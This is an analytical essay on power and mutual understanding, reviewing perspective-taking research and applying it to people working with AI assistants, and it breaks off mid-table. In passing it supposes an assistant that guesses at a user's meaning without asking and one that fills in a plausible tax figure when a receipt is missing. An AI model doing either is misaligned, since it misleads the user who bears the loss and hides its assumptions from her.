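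A more serious doubt is that subordinates may have the advantage simply because bosses are easier to read. How accurately one person reads another depends partly on how clearly the other shows what he thinks. Bosses perhaps have less reason to hide their opinions, like the employers who chatted in front of Judith Rollins as if she were not there. Kenny and colleagues couldn't test this explanation with their data, but they say in a footnote that earlier studies favored it. If so, subordinates can understand their bosses better than their bosses understand them without trying any harder.

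### Feeling powerful and the letter E

Other researchers have tested whether power affects perspective-taking without giving anyone a boss. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. They then asked everyone to draw a capital E on their own forehead. People could draw it so that someone facing them could read it, or from their own point of view, which made it backwards to everyone else. Those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it backwards.

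In another of their experiments, 42 students did the same writing task and then read a story about a bad dinner at a restaurant recommended by a colleague's friend. The colleague wrote to the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume the friend would recognize the sarcasm. On average, they rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend at 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the low-power group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study.

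Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 universities and colleges. This time the averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, and only one of the samples showed a significant effect. The high-power average was practically the same as in 2006, but the low-power average had dropped by a whole point, so the original finding seems to have come from about twenty low-power students who were unusually good at setting aside what they knew. Power also had no more effect on people who wrote more about it.

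Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk repeated the letter-E experiment and presented the results in a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al.* (2017). They ran the original procedure in person and adapted it for American and British volunteers online. Only the online Americans' results were in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean that power made no difference, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.33. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, and also with a moderate effect in either direction. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed replication by Ebersole and colleagues.

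These results are a good reason to stop citing the letter E experiment as proof that power makes people self-centered. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that real bosses neglect to model their staff, because a student who spends five minutes remembering a summer job as a shift supervisor doesn't control anyone's pay, and nobody in the laboratory depends on her.

### When people higher up read others better

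Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu combined the results of many studies in *The vertical dimension of social relations and accurate interpersonal perception* (2015) and found no simple rule relating people's position to how accurately they perceive others. They counted several things as a high position, including a role assigned by an experimenter, a high social class and a dominant personality.

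On standard tests, in which everyone judges the same recordings or photographs, people of higher social class interpreted cues more accurately. People whom experimenters had put in a higher position remembered more of what others had said. In live interactions, the setting closest to the bookstore interviews, a higher position led to lower accuracy about what the other person's cues meant, but Hall and her coauthors warned that methodological problems put this result in doubt.

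Standard tests avoid the problem that bosses may be easier to read, because everyone judges the same person. But participants have no relationship with that person. The tests therefore measure a general ability to read people, while the argument about hierarchies is mostly about how people use that ability when someone matters to them. A man who is mediocre at judging photographs of strangers, who have no power over him, may still know exactly what his supervisor's sigh means.

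The same problem affects a study that seems directly relevant to the example of dependent wives. In *Subordination and Sensitivity to Nonverbal Cues* (1994), Hall and Halberstadt tested how well 83 women who worked at a large university could read tone of voice in short clips. They also measured how subordinate each woman was at home and at work, including how traditional her marriage was and where her salary ranked. Women with less traditional marriages and less traditional views about gender were better at reading a woman's voice. This counts against the idea that subordination improves people's social skills in general, since the most subordinate women should then have done best. But the study didn't test how well the women could read their own husbands, so it provides little evidence about that.

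The finding on social class has a similar limit. Richer people tend to have more schooling and possibly more practice at tests, either of which could help them on a test of emotion recognition. Still, if low status made people more perceptive across the board, we would expect poorer people to score higher.

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) went further and argued that power itself makes people better at reading others. They ran four studies. In the first (76 participants), they gave people high- or low-power positions and had them interact. In the second (134 participants), they exposed people to words related to power or to its absence, and in the third (96 participants), they asked people to remember having or lacking power. In the fourth (157 participants), they told people to identify with an egoistic, an empathic or a neutral leadership style. They measured accuracy differently each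 time, and the powerful consistently did better.

The third study used much the same method as Galinsky and colleagues but got the opposite result, and it had only 96 participants, compared with 2,969 in the replication. Reminding people of power may have very little effect in either direction. The first study is more persuasive because it gave people actual roles, but it was not large.

The fourth study suggests a possible reason the findings conflict. In *Power and Social Information Processing*, a review of the field, Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese conclude that powerful people are neither more nor less accurate at reading others overall, and that how they understand their power matters more. Those who see it as a responsibility toward others read people better than those who see it as an opportunity for themselves. The 2015 analysis found a similar pattern for personality. People with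 an empathic, responsible kind of dominance were more accurate than others. Those with an egoistic, aggressive kind tended to be less accurate, but according to the review this link was not statistically significant.

The review also describes research in which people who held power illegitimately were quicker to spot anger in others than people who held it legitimately, as we would expect if people model those who can hurt them. A boss whose position is shaky depends on how his subordinates feel about him, so he has a reason to watch for trouble. A boss who feels responsible for his staff also has a reason to understand them. An experiment that only compares high power with low power won't detect these motives.

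### Which version of the claim holds up

These experiments measure accuracy, so the claim they test least is that subordinates put in more effort. The closest evidence is about attention. According to Schmid Mast and colleagues, powerful people spend more time on information about others that fits a stereotype, as Fiske's theory predicts. But this finding is about which information they attend to, not how hard they work to understand someone, and the review also cites research in which power made people think in a more controlled, less automatic way. The case for unequal effort therefore rests mostly on Graeber's examples and on arguments about dependence.

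Kenny's 20 pairs are the best evidence that subordinates are more accurate about the individuals above them, but a large and messy literature shows no overall effect. A more useful test would repeat the bookstore interview with hundreds of people and have each boss interview several applicants, to show whether his opinions follow the real differences among them. Giving the applicants something to lose would be even better. In the original experiment, nobody got or lost a job, and the two students had no history together and dealt with each other for only a quarter of an hour. If people study those they depend on, an experiment with so little dependence should find only a small difference. An employee who has worked for the same person for three years and needs the salary might know far more about him than these experiments can show.

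The best-supported claim is that subordinates know how their bosses see them better than bosses know how their subordinates see them. Snodgrass found this repeatedly, and Boucher and colleagues found it again, both in person and over text. Subordinates' meta-accuracy was also the highest of the four scores, both before and after Kenny's subtraction. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing the role, but that matters less here. An applicant who realizes that her interviewer sees her as polite and not very dominant is right about her reputation, whether she learned it from his face or inferred it from the situation.

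This is a much narrower kind of understanding than Graeber had in mind, though. Knowing what earns approval is useful to anyone whom others judge, perhaps including an AI model in training, but it differs from knowing what the judge wants or why. A subordinate can know exactly what her boss thinks of her and still misunderstand what he is trying to achieve. None of Snodgrass's 13 items covered subordinates' understanding of their bosses' goals.

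## Who counts as the superior when the assistant is more capable

When a self-employed translator asks an assistant to prepare her tax return, it is hard to say which of the two is the subordinate. She has the authority, because she decides what the assistant should do and can stop it whenever she likes. But the assistant is more capable at tax law, and she depends on it, since she will pay the penalty if it misreads her records.

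It is fairly clear who the superior was for a 1950s wife or a domestic servant, who took orders and also had more to lose. The claim about subordinates doesn't separate authority from dependence, and it mostly leaves out capability. In the translator's case, these three factors lead to different predictions. If people model whoever gives them orders, the assistant should model her. If they model whoever can hurt them by getting things wrong, she should model the assistant, and increasingly so as she forgets how to do her tax return herself. If whoever is better at modeling does it, the assistant should again model her, although being good at tax law doesn't guarantee being good at understanding a translator.

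Human relationships also mix the three in different ways:

| Relationship | Gives the orders | More capable at the task | Stands to lose more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and baby | Parent | Parent | Baby |
| Minister and senior official | Minister | Official | Often the minister |
| Elderly man and the carer he employs | The man | Carer | He could get hurt; she could lose her wages |
| User and assistant | User | Often the assistant | User |

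Parents model their baby because the baby can't model them, regardless of who has the authority or more to lose. The elderly man's case is closer to the translator's. He tells his carer when he wants to get up, but she knows how to lift him safely, and he could break a hip if she misjudges his balance. A good carer watches him closely. He has good reason to watch her too, and after a month he probably knows which days she is in a hurry.

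### Least collaborative effort

Conversation between people who know different amounts is the best-studied of these mixed cases. The theory behind it comes from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, whose task used 12 abstract figures that vaguely resembled people. Over six rounds, a "director" described the figures to a "matcher" behind a screen, who had to put her copies in the same order. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) reports that directors went from an average of 42 words per figure to ten, and pairs went from an average of five turns to two.

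Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by the partners' wish to keep their joint effort low, which they call the principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers help with repairs, which they would have no reason to do if they minimized only their own work. They also constantly start with phrases they suspect won't do, which they would avoid if they tried to get everything right the first time. They do this because they are short of time, because the full description would be too much to take in at once, or because they don't know what their partner will accept. It often takes less effort to try something and let the partner object.

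How much speakers shorten their descriptions depends on their partner's reactions. In an older experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, people talking to an active partner cut their descriptions from ten words to two, while people recording theirs on tape for a partner to hear later didn't shorten them at all.

The principle concerns the partners' total effort and leaves open how they divide it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think the heavier burden usually falls on the listener, who is in the best position to judge whether she has understood. She is also under pressure to accept what she hears. Objecting might offend the speaker or make her look incompetent, so she sometimes pretends to understand and hopes the gaps will be filled later. A user and an assistant take turns as the listener. The assistant is the listener when the translator makes her request, and if it guesses at her meaning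 and carries on, the effect is much the same as pretending to understand. When it replies with a page about depreciation, the translator becomes the listener and may accept the page without understanding it.

How the principle applies to an assistant depends on how we count a machine's effort. If a few seconds of computing count for almost nothing, minimizing joint effort means minimizing the user's effort, and the assistant should do nearly everything. But only the translator knows that half of her phone calls are for work. She could tell the assistant this in one sentence, and it could reason for an hour without finding it out.

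### What experts can tell about novices

In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark published an experiment in which pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom didn't, arranged pictures of the city's landmarks. Partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost immediately and adjusted. Those who knew the city described a landmark when its name would mean nothing to their partner, and also supplied the names, which the newcomers picked up. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) note in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* that these pairs also became more efficient with repetition. In their own experiment, one pair went from using 54 words for a figure to using four. So the experts modeled the novices, the novices learned from the experts, and both made the task shorter.

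Experts do this partly by listening to how people use names. A speaker who isn't sure that her partner knows a name often adds a description, as in "Gramercy Park, the little one with the locked gate". Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, tested what a listener can learn from such wording. They trained two students for three weeks as experts in an invented game with named monsters, and paired them with 32 novices who had played some of it. Players met the monsters in a fixed order, so anyone who knew a late name probably knew the earlier ones. The experts used their partners' wording to estimate more accurately which names they both knew. Only two experts took part, but in a second experiment people could also infer from one name and description which other names their partner was likely to know.

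Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus also defend the habit of assuming that other people know what we know, which looks like a failure of modeling. Most people talk mainly to people like themselves, so their own knowledge is a sensible first guess about a partner's, which they can then correct. This defense is much weaker for an expert who deals with the public, and weaker still for an assistant. If the assistant assumed that the translator knew as much tax law as it does, it would be wrong, as it would be about nearly everyone.

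An assistant often has only a line or two of text from which to judge a user's expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, questions from two multi-subject test sets and asked it to judge how expert the person asking was. It judged each question five times, choosing one of five levels or "unknown" each time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, its repeated judgments scored 41 on one set and 31 on the other. Some other prompts made its judgments much more consistent on one of the sets, but mainly because it then answered "unknown" about 90% of the time.

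"Unknown" is a good answer here because a test question contains little information about who is asking, and anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. Greater capability helps an assistant interpret what users reveal and might make its judgments more consistent, but it can't supply what users leave out. When Cao and Huang let the assistant question the user first, an average of 1.2 rounds of questions nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates.

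### Signing what the expert has written

A new minister may have the legal right to decide every matter brought to her, but officials who have worked on water policy for twenty years write the papers and choose which options she sees. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call her right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials own none of a bureaucracy's machinery but may largely control it. They note that a president effectively controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

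In their mathematical model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first. By working at it, the superior finds out what they are all worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. What happens next depends on who has found out:

- If the superior knows, she picks her favorite project and gains *B*.
- If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favorite. She accepts it, because choosing blindly would be worse. On average she gains α*B*, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his interests match hers.
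- If neither knows, they do nothing.

Her expected payoff is therefore

u = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − g(*E*)

where g(*E*) is the cost of her own effort. Suppose she is informed 20% of the time and he is informed 90% of the time. She then makes the real decision in 20% of cases, he makes it in 72%, and in 8% nothing happens. She could have overruled him every time.

The formula also implies that becoming informed, when she otherwise wouldn't be, is worth (1 − *e*α)*B* to her. If *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, this is 60 with a subordinate who is informed half the time, but only 24 with one who is informed 95% of the time. The more often he is informed, the less reason she has to learn about the projects, and the more decisions he effectively makes. When he decides, she gets his favorite project, worth 80 to her on average, instead of her own, which would have been worth 100.

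Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, such as urgent decisions and a superior with too much to oversee. They mention that outside examiners of a doctoral thesis usually have to accept it if they only get involved once the text is finished. A user who first looks at an agent's work when a forty-page report arrives is in a similar position, and so is someone who runs six agents at once.

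The superior in this model studies the projects rather than the subordinate, because Aghion and Tirole assume she already knows α. A real minister has to find out α for herself. Even if she can't judge a paper on water policy, she can learn that its author always recommends whatever makes the least work for his department. So the person with formal authority has a strong reason to model the person without it. The translator can't check the tax law either, but she could learn whether her assistant tends to fill in a plausible figure when a receipt is missing.

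### When studying the assistant pays

Whether she should bother depends on how much is at stake and how much studying would help. As an illustration, suppose she should study her partner if

*L* × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) > *c*

*L* is what she loses by misreading it, p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are her chances of reading it right without and with the study, and *c* is the cost of studying. Reading an assistant right means correctly predicting what it will do with her request. The numbers here are invented:

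| | Minutes at stake | Chance of reading it right | Expected saving | Cost of studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 60 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Better assistant | 60 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Better assistant, bigger task | 600 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Studying the ordinary assistant is barely worth it, and studying the better one isn't, because her assumption that it will do what she means is already right nine times out of ten. Studying the better one becomes worthwhile when more than 200 minutes are at stake, and at 600 minutes the expected benefit is three times the time spent. A more capable assistant therefore gives people less reason to model it for small jobs. But if they also start to trust it with much larger jobs, their reason to model it can become stronger than before.

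She may also be able to reuse what she learns. If ten minutes of study saves her three minutes on every later task of the same kind, she will have saved more time than she spent by the fourth task, unless the developer replaces the model first.

People are unlikely to judge these chances well. A user who interprets her assistant correctly 90% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting ten good results in a row. After such a run, she could easily conclude that it never misunderstands her and then give it the 600-minute task.

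### Where the comparison with a subordinate breaks down

Unlike a servant who could lose her job, an assistant has no livelihood to lose, so *L* is zero for it in any ordinary sense, and by the rule it would never study anyone. Its efforts to work out what the translator wants come from its training. If it was trained to be attentive, it will be attentive even to a user with no power, and if it wasn't, the translator's threat to cancel her subscription probably won't help much. The company that makes the assistant would lose money if she cancelled, but one subscriber matters as little to it as one shopper does to the supermarket.

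She can also supervise an assistant more closely than a person without discouraging it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose boss often overrules him has less to gain from finding good projects, so he puts in less effort. This is their main reason for delegating formal authority. An assistant with fixed weights doesn't become less motivated over months of having its suggestions rejected, so the minister's best argument for leaving her officials alone doesn't apply to the translator.

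Learning is more one-sided between a user and an assistant than between two people, because unless the product saves notes, only the user can get better at working with the other. The director and the matcher both remembered "the ice skater". One pair never agreed on what a figure looked like, and the director settled on calling it "your monk and my machine gun", which worked only because each knew how the other saw it. People also seem to realize that such agreements belong to a particular pair. Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which speakers who had got used to saying "the dress shoe", when "the shoe" would have been enough, tended to drop the extra word with a new partner. A user who opens a new chat and asks for "the usual format" may not have noticed that she has a new partner.

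When an assistant does save its conversations, the advantage may go the other way. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a system which records every exchange gains power over a person who forgets most of them. They imagine a financial assistant reminding a user that a year ago she regretted her impulsive January purchases. This may help her, but it also makes the assistant the authority on what she said. In a dispute over a refused loan, the company could quote old conversations that she has no copy of. Drawing on Emerson's theory, they argue that the imbalance exists even if nobody exploits it, because people who expect a permanent record may watch what they say.

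The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The power it describes belongs mainly to the company that keeps the records. Even with a complete record of what a user said, the assistant may still misunderstand her. For example, it may retrieve the remark about January and miss that she has since doubled her income.

The number of users matters too. A manager has to divide her week among her staff, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, so the translator doesn't get less of the model's time when a million other people are using it. However, every user gets the same weights, and a developer has good reason to tune those weights to what users have in common. By the rule above, raising the chance of a correct reading from 0.90 to 0.91 saves 36 seconds on a task with an hour at stake, which is too little to justify the effort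 for one task, but it saves 10,000 hours over a million such tasks. A developer therefore has reason to study users in general far more thoroughly than any user would study the model, and can do so without learning anything about this translator.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published how they expect their models to handle users' intentions. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. The translator's authority is therefore limited, like the dean's over the professor. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI asks the assistant to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to infer the goal behind it from the context. If a request is unclear, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking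 a question. When a wrong guess would do little harm, it should usually go ahead and mention what it has assumed. This is much like the rule for the translator, except that the assistant decides whether to ask, and she bears the loss if it guesses wrong.

Anthropic goes into more detail in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It wants Claude to consider what a user is asking for right now, the deeper aim behind the request, and the unstated standards she expects an answer to meet. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but she presumably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. Anthropic warns against reading too much or too little into a request. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for an essay to flow better hasn't asked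 for a new argument. When a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask the user what she means.

Anthropic often compares Claude to an employee, but concedes that Claude isn't paid and can't quit or consent the way a person can. It uses the comparison to describe a standard of conduct, and doesn't claim that Claude owes this conduct in return for wages. The companies still want the assistant to do most of the modeling, though their statements aren't evidence that the models succeed at it.

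Anthropic also suggests that when Claude can't check the purpose of a request, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. This is sensible for a system that can't see who is typing, but it means Claude models a group of people rather than the particular user. The best policy for everyone who might write "make this shorter" could well be a summary, which is what the student with the essay got.

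## What users must know about a model to get good work from it

Someone who asks an assistant to "write a toast for Taylor" will get a generic one. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this request with a longer one, in which the user explains that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and asks for a heartwarming five-minute toast with a humorous twist and a mention of golf.

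To write the longer request, the speaker has to know what she wants, find words that will get it from this assistant, and anticipate errors the result might contain, such as a story about a fishing trip that never happened. She mostly needs to know Taylor and the guests to know what she wants, but she has to model the assistant to choose the words and anticipate the errors.

Subramonyam and colleagues describe three gaps that roughly match these parts of the job. Users may not know which goals a model can help with, how to instruct it, or what to expect back. The researchers call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning, and argue that older software mostly spared people from it. Someone who clicks a Bold button already knows that she wants bold text, and can see that it is available. A chat box accepts any request but doesn't show which ones will work, so a user's wrong idea of what the assistant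 can do may limit what she asks for. If she assumes that it can't write verse, for example, she won't ask for a toast in rhyme.

A user who wants help writing a toast could send a vague request and correct the result, as people do in conversation. But people tend to fixate on the first examples they see, so a bland first draft may stop her from thinking of a better kind of toast.

The gulf of envisioning is a theory, and the paper doesn't measure its size. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes how people without expertise in AI tried and failed to design prompts. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still treats the gulf as an open problem. It calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and for models that understand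 their users better.

### A skill separate from doing the task alone

Some people are much better than others at working with a model, and they are not always the best at the task itself. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalyzed a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with the help of a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The analysis covers 396 questions and 11,008 answers.

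Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's abilities, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people used them.

To separate the two skills, they gave each person two ability scores, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty:

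Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If her ability is one point higher, her chance is 73%.

The correlation between people's ability when working alone (θ) and their ability with AI (κ) was 0.34, so the first leaves 88% of the variation in the second unexplained. This probably overstates how separate the skills are, because three questions are a very short test. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which leaves about 59% unexplained. A statistical model with two abilities still predicted the answers better than a model with one, so the skills do seem to differ. People who did well alone tended to do best with AI, but those who did badly alone gained the most, partly because they had more room to improve.

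Copying the model's answers can't easily explain all of the gain, because people also beat their solo performance on questions that their model got wrong at least half the time in separate tests. This doesn't fully rule out copying, since a model that is right 40% of the time will still give some users the correct answer. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalyzed an older experiment in which people saw a fixed recommendation and couldn't ask about it. On all 23 questions where that recommendation was wrong, people who had seen it did worse than people working alone. Being able to question the AI may protect people from some of its errors, though the two experiments also used different tasks and systems.

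### Scoring perspective-taking from prompts

Riedl and Weidmann suspected people who did well with AI were better at working out what it knew. They had another model, GPT-4.1, read everything a user wrote about a question and rate it from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Its instructions listed signs such as noticing what the AI doesn't know, mentioning one's own level ("I'm a beginner in physics") and asking "could you be wrong?"

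Users whose messages scored higher for perspective-taking did better with AI. A score one point higher went with an extra 0.65 points of ability when working with AI, beyond any advantage when working alone, which is enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 66%. The evidence for this difference is weak. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.26, and it includes zero when the analysis starts from looser assumptions about how large the effect might be. For working alone, the estimate was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so perspective-takers may also have an advantage on their own, but the study didn't establish one.

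The theory-of-mind ratings also measure more than perspective-taking, and to some extent they reward good use of a model. A user could raise her score by writing "hello" or "thanks", and could lower it by writing "answer this question" without including the question. That omission would spoil the reply regardless of what she believed about the AI's mind. The instructions also treat it as a bad sign when a user asks the AI to decide a moral question that people are clearly better placed to judge.

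Riedl and Weidmann tried a narrower scale that left out greetings and other signs of rapport, and the estimate rose from 0.65 to 1.53. But scores on that scale varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.94, so the advantage for a user one standard deviation above average is about 0.6 on both scales. The association therefore doesn't depend on politeness, but it isn't stronger on the narrower scale.

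Thirty-two people also rated 120 of the conversations. Individual raters barely agreed with one another (reliability was 0.13, where 1 is perfect). The paper reports 0.83 for the averaged ratings, but by the standard formula, that would take about 32 raters per conversation. Each conversation had about five, which gives roughly 0.43. Ratings from different language models agreed far more closely than people's did, but the models may apply the same criteria for perspective-taking.

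GPT-4.1 also rated the AI's replies. Users who showed more perspective-taking on other questions got better replies, while users who were better at answering questions on their own did not. The same user also got better replies on questions where they showed more perspective-taking than usual, which makes it less likely that a fixed trait, such as general experience with AI, explains everything. As Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, this doesn't show that thinking about the AI caused the better replies, because a clear prompt could get a good reply even if its writer gave no thought to what the AI knew. The study's controls for length, spelling and readability account for only some of the difference in clarity between prompts.

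One of those controls was how far a user's messages departed from the original wording of the question. The further they departed, the worse the replies were. With a well-written exam question, pasting in all of it was apparently a good strategy. Someone else had already decided what to ask and how to word it, whereas the person with the toast has to decide both herself.

An experiment could settle the matter by teaching a random half of the users to think about what the model knows. It would also need newer models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and a current model would probably answer most of these questions correctly from a pasted prompt, so users' skill would make little difference.

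### Does only the human adapt?

Riedl and Weidmann also suggest that "the human adapts to the AI" while current models don't yet adapt to the human. Their argument for this is indirect. If each side were adjusting to the other, they reason, some users should do better or worse on some questions than the user's general ability and the question's general difficulty would predict. They found no such pattern and took this as a sign that only one side was adjusting.

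The study could easily have missed a pattern of this kind. Each person answered each question only once with AI, so a special fit between a user and a question would look the same as luck. The study could test only whether the boost from AI varied from user to user across easy, medium and hard questions. Its simulations show that this test would reliably detect such differences only if their standard deviation was at least 0.63 points of ability, which is enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into a 65% chance.

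However, a larger study wouldn't fix the reasoning, because the presence or absence of an uneven pattern is only weak evidence of which side adapts. A good tutor who adjusts every explanation to the student may raise all her students' marks by a similar amount, so the marks wouldn't show that she had adapted. A student who questions a textbook well about physics but badly about ethics would produce an uneven pattern, although the textbook never changes.

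Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's message, which is also some direct evidence that models adjust to their users. But matching a user's vocabulary is a shallow adaptation and may not help her. A better test would be to give one user the explanation a model wrote for another user with the same question. If she did just as well with it, the model's adjustments weren't helping her much.

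The claim is more convincing over the long term, because only the user changes internally. Fabes, Martin and colleagues note in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) that what a companion chatbot "learns" about its user is stored in files that someone can edit or replace.

### What users added to a model upgrade

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured more directly how users adapt. In December 2023 they gave people a target picture and at least ten tries to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. Their analysis covers 1,893 people. One group used DALL-E 2, another used the newer DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts first. Nobody knew which version they had. The generators kept no memory of earlier tries, so only the users could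 learn from them.

People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the extra words were as descriptive as the rest. Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to see how much the wording mattered.

| Prompts written for | Run on | Similarity to the target, compared with DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2 |
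|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not statistically significant) |

About half of the gain came from using the old prompts with the new model, and the other half from writing new prompts. This split is a rough estimate. Judging by its *p*-value of 0.024, the contribution of the new prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small fraction of the total gain to most of it.

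In the last row of the table, the more detailed prompts didn't noticeably help DALL-E 2, which suggests that its users weren't simply putting in less work. Through trial and error, people seem to have learned how much detail their model could use, without knowing how it worked.

GPT-4's automatic rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. It often added details that the user didn't want or slightly changed the meaning, because it was meant to produce attractive, detailed pictures and the user was trying to copy a particular one. Users couldn't see the rewriting, so one who found an unwanted lamp in her picture couldn't tell whether her own words had put it there, which would make it harder to learn from her mistakes. Someone who only wanted a pleasant picture of a harbor might well have welcomed the help. The experiment covers one upgrade of one kind of model, and its participants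 knew exactly what they wanted because they had the target picture in front of them.

### Guessing where a model will fail

People also have to decide which jobs to give a model without being able to test it on everything first. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from what they have seen a model do. Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

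For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, they generalized much as they would about a person, which can mislead them. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions in one question but got an almost identical question wrong. People who saw the correct answer had become more confident that it would get the other one right.

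Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, so a user who gives it only arithmetic problems will never get a wrong answer. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with easy ones, and it will get those wrong.

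They then tested eight real models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might in medicine, GPT-4 had the worst fit, with a score of 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca had the best, with 0.392.

This result is weak evidence that better models make the problem worse. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, and hardly at all on how many it got wrong. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed, though GPT-4 failed fewer. The beliefs were also estimates from a small language model trained on the survey, and the participants didn't know which model they were judging. The result does show that people had trouble anticipating any of these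 models' errors.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that questions people found easy tended to be easy for models too. But larger models trained to follow instructions still had no range of easy questions that users could count on them to answer correctly. In a follow-up document, they collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and those models are now old too.

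People can do better when they can see the model's reasoning. Some participants in Riedl and Weidmann's data answered on their own before consulting the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer was right and the AI had done badly on that question in separate tests, or the person was wrong and the AI had done well. The percentage of right answers that people kept, plus the percentage of wrong answers that they replaced with the AI's correct one, came to 147%. The total would have been 100% if their choices hadn't depended on who was right. For example, people who stuck with 60% of their answers regardless would have kept 60% of the right ones and replaced 40% of the wrong ones. People could therefore partly tell when to trust the AI, though they were far from the perfect score of 200%.

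Good judgment remains useful when a model improves. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people using GPT-4o changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, mostly ones that GPT-4o could answer correctly. A user may misread a correct explanation or word a question so badly that she gets a wrong one.

### Whether the work shrinks as models improve

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple formula for how users and models combine. The quality of a result depends on the model's capability θ (unrelated to the ability score above), the user's skill *s* and her effort *x*:

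Q = 1 − e<sup>−θ*sx*</sup>

If each unit of effort costs her *k*, her best choice is to put in ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*) units, which gives a quality of 1 − *k*/(θ*s*). With a skill of 1 and a cost of 0.1, this works out as follows:

| Model's capability | Best amount of effort | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
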